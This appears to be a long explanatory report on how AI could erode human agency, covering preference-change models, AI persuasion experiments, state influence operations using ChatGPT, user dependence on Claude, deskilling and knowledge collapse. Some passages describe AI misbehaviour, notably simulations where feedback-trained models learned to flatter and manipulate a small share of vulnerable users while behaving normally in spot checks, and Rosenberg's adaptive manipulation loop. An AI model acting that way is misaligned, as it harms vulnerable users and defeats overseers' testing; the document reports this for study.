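In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to normal. Bob scores the theories −100 in his normal state and +100 when he is a conspiracy theorist. Suppose doing nothing scores zero and the AI has five days.

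| Whose preferences count | Conspiracy theories every day | Doing nothing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −500 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Bob as he is each day | +300 | 0 | Show them |
| Bob as he ends up | +500 | 0 | Show them |

The middle total comes from one bad day followed by four good ones. Bob ends up satisfied under either policy, so asking him at the end wouldn't reveal which policy respected his agency.

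Always using the starting preferences protects Bob here, but if the AI first met him when he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one and pull him back whenever he drifted towards normal. The rule can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

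They also examine five other rules. An AI could serve the preferences that people would have developed without it, but it would give up on helping them develop better ones, and it could still push Derek into poetry. An AI forbidden to influence preferences at all could often do nothing. An AI that looks only one step ahead may still offer clickbait, because the user's disappointment comes later. If an AI serves one set of preferences as the correct one, somebody must decide which set that is. Finally, an AI could be allowed to act only when every possible version of the person would prefer this to inaction, but in Bob's case it would never act. All eight rules either allow influence that people may not want or make the AI too cautious to be much use.

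More data wouldn't solve the problem, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the AI knows every preference and how each one changes. The scores may not contain the answer. Suppose the AI gives Bob violin lessons that he hates at first and later loves, with the same scores as for the conspiracy theories. Many people would now want the lessons to continue, plausibly because they make Bob a better judge of music, while the conspiracy theories make him a worse judge of evidence, a difference the scores don't record.

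The model doesn't let people directly state preferences about how their preferences change, though these are close to what Frankfurt thought most important. If Bob could ask the AI in advance not to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, that would help. But a devout twenty-year-old might also ask it never to let him lose his faith, and wish at forty that it hadn't complied. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

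### Was there ever any untouched agency to lose?

Some critics say that people have no agency free of outside influence for AI to erode. Everyone learns language from other people, along with much of their religion, taste and idea of a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics of autonomy who think such ties partly make us who we are, so we can never step back from all of them.

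They are probably right, and a definition of agency that required freedom from all influence would apply to nobody. But agency requires only that people can question some influences while relying on others. A girl from a strict religious home can compare what her parents believe with what she has learned from a teacher, a novel and a friend. She didn't invent any of these ideas, but she can reach a conclusion that none of those people planned for her.

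Influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every kind of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man still has no excuse for shoving a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. Koralus makes a related point about cities. Every old city has a layout, but many layouts grew out of countless separate decisions, without an overall planner. Similarly, choices always come in some form, but a few companies don't have to design that form for everyone.

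The critics' point still means that we should measure erosion against the influences people would actually have had without AI. By that measure, some people would be better off with AI. Many villages once had one church, one school and no newspaper, and an AI that explained ten religions might have given a child there more agency. The danger is greater where a few similar systems replace many sources that disagreed.

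### Scoring agency from 0 to 1

Sienicki and Sienicki propose a score for human agency, H, which runs from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where their influence is strong and effective. To score well, people need to be able to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules that govern AI, but they don't need to supervise every machine.

A separate number, Q, is the probability that people avoid losing their agency for good once a specified dangerous process has begun. To use invented figures, a country under foreign occupation that will end in two years might have an H of 0.2 and a Q of 0.95. A rich democracy that had just handed its courts, army and tax system to AI under contracts that nobody could cancel might still have an H of 0.8, but a Q of only 0.5. The current level of agency is therefore a poor guide to whether people will lose it for good.

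Both numbers help estimate expected loss. A fall in H could indicate severity, and 1 − Q is the chance that the loss is permanent. But a society that lost its agency for two centuries and then regained it would count as having avoided permanent loss, so Q can't replace the recovery rate.

Sienicki and Sienicki say that nobody has calibrated their scale, and they leave open how influence is shared among people and which decisions people must be able to contest. A usable score would also have to measure each part of agency:

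- **Beliefs:** With volunteers' permission, researchers could plant errors in an AI adviser's answers and count how many people notice.
- **Aims:** They could show people how a system had shaped what they want and ask whether they still want it.
- **Choices:** They could take the adviser away for a month and see which decisions people can manage alone.
- **Effect:** They could record how often, and how quickly, a clear majority that objects to an AI system's decision gets it changed.

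Averaging the four scores can mislead. If people score 0.9 for beliefs, aims and choices but 0 for effect, their average is 0.675, even though they have no say in anything. Multiplying the scores gives 0, which seems closer to the truth. Averaging across people can mislead too. A society where everyone scores 0.28 has the same average as one where a tenth of people score 1 and the rest score 0.2, though only in the second might a small group run everything.

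Q is even harder to measure, since nobody can run a trial to see whether a loss is permanent. Researchers could check whether people still have the means to regain lost agency, such as elections that can change what AI is allowed to decide, rival suppliers, and workers who can still do the job themselves. If officials ran the tax office without AI for one week every year, a country would have some evidence that it could take back control.

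## Persuasion by AI: experiments and what follows from them

Researchers know more about AI's effect on people's beliefs than about its effect on the other parts of agency, because they can ask people for an opinion, let them talk to a chatbot and then ask again. A single conversation can clearly change what many people think, but it is much less clear that such changes could weaken people's control over their own beliefs for decades.

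### A conversation as a feedback loop

Rosenberg fears conversational AI because of what he calls the AI manipulation problem. A system tries to influence a user, observes the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again until the user does what a sponsor wants. Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat, which adjusts the heating until the room reaches a set temperature. The sponsor's aim corresponds to the set temperature, and the user to the room.

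Suppose a company wants a woman to buy its new phone. A billboard can advertise the phone's excellent camera, but she may not care about cameras. A chatbot could find out that the price worries her, suggest monthly payments, notice that she dislikes debt, and then mention that her old phone will soon stop getting security updates. Rosenberg likens social media campaigns to buckshot fired at broad groups, and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles". He also expects the agents to keep records and learn over time whether facts, emotional appeals or playing on insecurities works best on a particular person.

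Human salespeople adjust to their customers too, but Rosenberg thinks AI will read people better, for example from tiny changes in their expression, complexion and pupils. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) extends the argument to AI glasses. It describes a short film in which a family eats at a restaurant and each member sees a different virtual waiter, designed to sell that person more. Rosenberg thinks such techniques could become common if the makers of these glasses earn their money from advertising.

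A chatbot could also learn to exploit people without any sponsor, because developers train chatbots partly on users' approval. Suppose users rate an honest reply 7 out of 10, while flattery gets a 10 from the 2% who are susceptible to it and a 4 from everyone else. Flattering everyone would average 4.12, so training would discourage it. But flattering only the susceptible users and being honest with the rest would average 7.06, slightly more than the 7 for honesty alone, so training would encourage the chatbot to recognise those users and flatter them.

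In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues found in simulations that language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to identify and manipulate vulnerable users, even when these were only 2% of the total. The models mostly treated other users normally, so developers who tested such a chatbot on a random sample of users could easily miss the manipulation.

### What makes AI persuasive

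In an early experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used an OpenAI model to try to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and the model replied to that evidence. In 2024, the researchers reported that three rounds of conversation had reduced belief in the theory by about a fifth on average.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covers ordinary politics and draws on nearly 77,000 responses from British adults. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models, and then rated their agreement again. The models argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. On average, people moved 9.4 points further towards that position than a control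 group that had no persuasive conversation.

As Rosenberg would expect, conversation worked better than a fixed message. It moved people 41% more than a 200-word text when OpenAI's GPT-4o produced both, and 52% more when GPT-4.5 did. But models gained only about 0.4 points from adapting the argument to a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases also to their age, gender and party. In American experiments, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. So far, the evidence for Rosenberg's loop is weaker than the evidence that chatbots persuade, although none of these experiments let a system watch people's faces or study them for months.

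Supplying a lot of information helped much more. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the models moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would persuade best. Using its choices made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive, whereas using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. With this method, a freely available model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build its own persuasive system and avoid the safeguards of the large AI companies.

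The same methods made the models less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that an AI combining all the most effective methods would move people by about 16 points, or 26 if they disagreed at first, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Lying doesn't seem to be what persuades people, because telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive. Perhaps accuracy falls because a model that has to produce dozens of supporting claims runs out of true ones.

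Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters before real elections. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The conversations increased support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

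The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one in ten Canadians and Poles, and about one in 25 Americans, had switched when researchers asked how they would vote if the election were held that day. The difference may mean that people are harder to persuade about a choice they have already heard debated for months. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence: Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) adds that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

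### Contests with campaign adverts, debaters and canvassers

AI overtook human persuaders quite recently. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) assessed language models as roughly equal to humans at writing persuasive content. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reported no evidence that a chatbot was more persuasive than a campaign video of a minute or less.

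Newer models are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people. Conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents, compared with 14 points for a short video of a human advocate. Part of this advantage probably comes from the conversations taking longer than the video, since the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. The study also complicates the finding about information, because telling models to concentrate on facts made Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's models less so.

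The hardest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. It also beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and ordinary members of the public by 8.2.

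The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at any point in their own conversations, but this produced no clear improvement. When the AI instead had to write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending each one, as the debaters did, its advantage disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. So AI seems to win mainly by producing more material in the same time, and it might lose much of its advantage in speech, because people can't listen as fast as AI can write.

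AI can also persuade people to act. In the same project, some participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI made them 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign.

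But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore gain a lot from AI just by getting its supporters to act. This changes the effect part of agency more than the beliefs part, often for the better, since the supporters are acting on views they already hold.

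### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk with a chatbot that openly argued with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to everyday life. They built their own chatbot service and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of that group also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

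The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions differ. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion would have shifted it by about 1 point, which is small enough to be due to chance.

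Hidden persuasion was weak partly because people seldom encountered it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even for people who did encounter the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

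People also rated the secretly instructed chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company that tried this would therefore risk losing customers for very little influence. It might gain more influence by training the model to persuade, which the researchers didn't try, or by feeding it biased sources. But the researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions, so hidden persuasion about abortion or a presidential candidate would probably have achieved even less.

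A small effect could still matter if a chatbot reached everyone, because one percentage point is enough to decide a close election. On these estimates, a secretly instructed chatbot that every voter used would shift about as many votes as an openly persuasive one that talked to one voter in 21.

### How Russian and Iranian operators used ChatGPT

Governments and their contractors already use AI for propaganda, but mostly without Rosenberg's loop. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two campaigns whose accounts the company had banned. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts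 for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million followers on Facebook. It also produced social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI found that stories in established media generally reached more people than posts from fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

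The operators of one Russian effort said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles hate. A Polish news report about one such event led a member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in some of these they took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

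CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, and that they were the first it had reported that it considered high-impact. But nobody measured whether the articles changed readers' opinions. OpenAI can also report only the campaigns it catches, and it would have no record of a government running a freely available model on its own computers.

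### From changed opinions to a long-run threat

Persuasion by AI can erode human agency over the long run only if five things are true. AI must persuade people better than other people do, it must reach them in large numbers, and someone who wants to steer them must control it. The effects must also last and accumulate, and counter-persuasion must not cancel them.

There is good evidence that AI persuades better than people in written conversations between strangers. Nobody has shown that it persuades better than a friend, a parent or a priest. The argument that AI persuasion threatens human agency hardly depends on AI being better than people, because a chatbot only as good as a canvasser could still talk to millions of people at once.

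Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, but rarely about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Companies selling phones or insurance might have more opportunities to persuade users than political campaigns would, since money and work come up more often than most political issues.

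Some of those who control AI clearly want to steer people. Besides the Russian and Iranian campaigns, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming data centres for families' higher electricity bills. AI companies have the means to go further. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball. Such crude attempts are easy to spot, and users can switch to a competitor unless their government controls every available chatbot.

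The weakest premise is that the effects last and accumulate. Most of them fade within months:

| Subject of the conversation | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of social media (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | about 60% |
| British policy issues, 2025 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| US presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues) | 1 month | about a third |
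| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | 2 months | nearly all |
| Donating to charity, 2026 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | about 4.5 months | none detected |
| British policy issues, 2026 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months | 14% |

In the longest follow-up, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. If it faded at a constant rate, it halved about every three and a half months, which is a recovery rate of about 2.3 a year. That is more than a hundred times faster than the faster-healing erosion in the invented example. The true rate probably isn't constant, since other experiments found that more than half the effect disappeared in the first month, so a small remainder could last for years. The conspiracy experiment also shows that some changes largely persist, perhaps because people remember a specific answer to evidence they had found convincing.

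Repeated persuasion could make up for this fading, just as repeated attacks can keep damaging systems that engineers repair quickly. The same formula, N × s / r, gives the average shift if the effects add up. One open conversation a month, each producing a 12.9-point shift, would give an average shift of 12 × 12.9 / 2.3, or about 67 points out of 100. This is hard to believe, because someone who has heard the best arguments ten times will learn little from hearing them again. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the hidden persuasion in their study grew stronger from week to week. But the study lasted eight weeks and used a new chatbot, so its result may not hold for a chatbot that people trust and have used for twenty years.

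Short-lived persuasion can also have permanent results if people make an irreversible decision while it lasts. A party might use AI to win one election and then change the rules so that it can't lose the next. Voters might return to their old opinions within a year, but by then they could not vote the party out. The effects of persuasion don't have to accumulate for this to happen, but the vote must be close, the winner must be willing to abuse power, and institutions must be too weak to stop that winner. Many elections have been decided without AI by margins smaller than these effects, and most of the winners did not abolish elections.

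There is little evidence on counter-persuasion, because people in these experiments usually heard only one side. Two parties with equally good AI might cancel out each other's efforts. But as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies that supply the AI would still have an advantage, because they could decide which positions it argues for. In commerce, rival phone makers' adverts may cancel each other out, but nobody pays for an AI to tell people that they don't need a new phone. People also have some resistance to persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that AI persuades people less when they think it is politically biased.

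### Paid participants, scarce attention and false beliefs

Sceptics point out that participants in a paid experiment lose nothing by being persuaded. Someone who moves ten points on a question about taxes doesn't pay more tax, and won't lose friends as they might if they changed parties. Some participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. The petitions and donations weaken these objections, since people gave their real names or gave up money. Effects that last many months are also hard to explain as politeness towards a researcher. But signing a petition takes a minute, and the money was a £1 bonus. These experiments don't show that AI can talk people into decisions with serious consequences for their own lives, such as leaving a job or refusing a vaccine.

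Getting and keeping people's attention is a more serious obstacle. In the contest with the debaters, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long arguing about policy with a machine. Vargiu and Nai add that in real politics many messages compete for attention, and people can avoid or ignore a source. The small effect of hidden persuasion supports the sceptics on this point.

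One reply is that AI won't need to win much more attention if people already spend their day with it. An assistant in someone's glasses could remark on every shop or headline they passed. That would solve the problem of reach, but a passing remark contains much less information than a conversation. When the secretly instructed chatbot mentioned basic income, it typically used about 54 words, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation. An assistant that said more would be easier to catch. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers change. This would work less well for glasses that showed every wearer something different.

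Persuasion can also correct false beliefs, as in the conspiracy experiment. Velez and colleagues report that across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. If AI gave voters more accurate information than the leaflets and adverts it replaced, they would be better able to form their own judgments. Whether it does so depends on who runs the AI. Other experiments have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, and participants in the contest with the debaters could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. Whether they thought it had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

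Even a lasting change of opinion isn't in itself a loss of agency, as long as people can still check what they hear. So a long-run study would have to measure more than opinions. It could give people a mix of true and false arguments every year, with time and rival sources to test them, and record whether they became worse at telling which were true.

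## Loss of agency without a manipulator: dependence, delegation and replacement

As Eisikovits argued, people can lose the habit of judging for themselves even if nobody manipulates them. A profession or a whole country could lose control of its affairs in much the same way, through choices that each seemed sensible at the time.

### What people hand over to Claude

The largest study of how people cede their judgment to AI uses conversations with Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million of them from one week in December 2025. AI models rated the conversations, so the researchers didn't have to read anyone's private messages. The ratings covered three kinds of harm: a user might come to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that isn't really theirs, or act against their own values. A transcript seldom reveals whether any of this happened,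 so the researchers mostly counted conversations in which it easily could. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Possible harm | Example of a severe case | Moderate cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Borrowed value judgments | A user trusts only Claude on questions of right and wrong | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
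| Actions against one's values | A user leaves decisions in many parts of life to Claude | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 8% of them had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users asked Claude what to write to someone they were dating, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. A few later said they regretted sending such messages because "it wasn't me".

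These people asked Claude what to do, and it told them. Nobody tricked them into giving up their judgment. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but people who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. Training an AI on such ratings alone could therefore encourage dependence, just as it can encourage flattery.

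At a rate of 1 in 1,300, someone who has three conversations a day would have nearly one severe case a year if cases were spread evenly. They probably aren't, but the researchers couldn't link conversations to the same person, so they can't tell whether a few vulnerable people have such conversations constantly or many people have them occasionally. Only the second pattern would suggest a broad erosion of agency.

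The study also can't show whether people's abilities declined, because it covers single conversations. Its closest measure is severe dependence, where users seem unable to get through the day without Claude. This appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because people were relying on Claude more, or because different people were leaving ratings.

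### Losing a skill, or never learning it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

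People can also become more confident while getting worse answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people could consult an AI about questions designed to test whether they stop to think. When the AI gave faulty advice, people did worse than those without AI, yet consulting it made them more confident. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. People with AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know something, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026).

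These experiments show people deferring to AI while they have it. Researchers can show that people have lost a skill only by testing them without the AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues did roughly this with records from four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. Something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall. If AI caused the fall, experienced doctors lost some of their skill within months.

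Students who rely on AI may never acquire a skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and did almost no harm to exam scores. Students can therefore use AI and still learn, though they may well prefer a chatbot that gives them the answers.

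These results weaken Altman's comparison with the pocket calculator. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they retained. It argues that calculators took over a narrow step and left the reasoning to the student. A chatbot can do the reasoning too. However, one widely reported piece of evidence for lasting harm is weak. Kosmyna and colleagues found less connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with AI, but *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) notes that the study was small and short, and that neuroscientists dispute whether lower connectivity means impaired thinking.

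### Voters who ask a chatbot

Before the 2026 midterm elections, an American voter named Hain let a chatbot research the candidates for him. He had done this himself in the past, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he now had neither the time nor the desire, adding, "I actually respect its intelligence, I guess." AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 21% of American adults said they had used, or planned to use, AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

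*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The error rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive during part of the test, but the nonprofit got similar results on Claude's ordinary website. A voter who turns up on the wrong day loses their say in the election, however carefully they have thought about the choice.

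Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI tested four leading chatbots on wider election questions and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers. But voters who avoid chatbots don't get perfect information either. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time, and one expert said a teacher would be delighted if students did as well with a search engine.

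Voters' agency also depends on whether anyone notices the errors. Readers of the same newspaper see the same mistake, and one of them can write in to complain. A chatbot may tell two neighbours different things, so its errors may be harder to notice. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying these differences, but think it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

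### How good answers could destroy shared knowledge

Frequent mistakes at least give people a reason to keep checking. An adviser that was nearly always right would remove that reason. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use a mathematical model to show how this could eventually hurt everyone, including people who get excellent advice. (Daron Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for other work.)

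The model distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both, and in the model, knowing about the patient is worthless without understanding the disease. When a doctor works hard on a difficult case, she mainly learns about her patient, but she also learns a little about the disease, which helps other doctors when she shares it. Since that benefit goes to them, she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

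Now suppose an AI tells her what is wrong with the patient. She sensibly makes less effort, and her patient may get better care than before, but her colleagues lose what she would have taught them. If everyone does the same, general knowledge changes from one period to the next like this:

1 / X<sub>next</sub> = 1 / (X + λE) + Σ²

X is the stock of general knowledge, E is everyone's combined effort, and λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort adds. Σ² measures how fast changes in the world make old knowledge out of date. With invented values of 1 for X, 1 for λE and 0.5 for Σ², people learn just enough to keep the stock at 1. If AI halves their effort, the stock falls to 0.86 in the next period and would settle at 0.78 if effort stayed at that level. But effort falls further, because studying a patient is less useful to a doctor who understands less about disease.

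Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people cut their effort when it becomes less rewarding. If the reward falls by 10%, people reduce their effort by 10% when the elasticity is 1 and by about 34% when it is 4. In this model, the threshold is 4. Once general knowledge is very scarce, halving the stock reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls only to a half, so knowledge recovers, but with an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth and knowledge dwindles towards zero.

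Above an elasticity of 4, a society therefore needs a minimum stock of general knowledge to avoid collapse, and more accurate AI raises that minimum. Past a certain level of accuracy, general knowledge collapses however much the society started with. Below an elasticity of 4, general knowledge doesn't collapse in this way, but more accurate AI still reduces it. In both cases, Acemoglu and his co-authors find that making AI more accurate can improve people's lives up to a point and then makes them worse. A regulator might therefore want to limit the accuracy of AI advice.

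There is some evidence for the first step. On Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi caution that programmers may be having the same discussions in private chats and company wikis. They also point out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the main result depends. A value above 4 seems unlikely for doctors, who can lose their licences if they stop learning, but more plausible for volunteers who answer strangers' questions.

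Kallel and El Louadi's strongest objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues partly allow for this in an extension of their model, in which AI adds a fixed amount of new knowledge in each period. General knowledge then never reaches zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. But if better AI also makes more discoveries, general knowledge could grow. AI already predicts the structures of proteins and proves new theorems, so a collapse of knowledge in biology or mathematics is hard to imagine. A collapse is more plausible in subjects where nobody can quickly check an answer, such as how to run a good school. Even if AI supplied all the general knowledge a society needed, people who didn't understand it would have less control over what was done with it.

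Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out older people. The model treats each generation as a set of identical people who make one choice about effort and are then replaced, but real generations overlap. A retired nurse who enjoys teaching may pass on what she knows even if it no longer pays to learn it. This would slow a collapse and might prevent it, as long as younger people want to listen.

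In the model, anything that helps people pool what they learn also increases general knowledge and makes collapse less likely, which suggests a more practical remedy than making AI worse. The design of the AI that does the pooling matters too. Using a companion model, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

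### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Two of its authors later worked on the study of Claude conversations. Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies and governments serve people fairly well. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the institutions need people to function. For example, a government that lets its population starve soon runs out of taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it.

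AI could remove human agency without anyone planning it. If one firm has people check every decision and its rival lets AI decide in seconds, the rival may take its customers. Governments face the same pressure from other governments. Individuals have their own reasons to replace people with AI. For example, an AI companion never gets tired of listening.

People have influence over the economy because they do most of the work and spend what they earn. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States. If AI did most jobs, wages would no longer give people that influence, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. In the milder version, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of a vast economy that mostly serves AI systems. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. People's influence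 may start to decline before AI can do their work, because few students will spend years learning a job they expect AI to take over.

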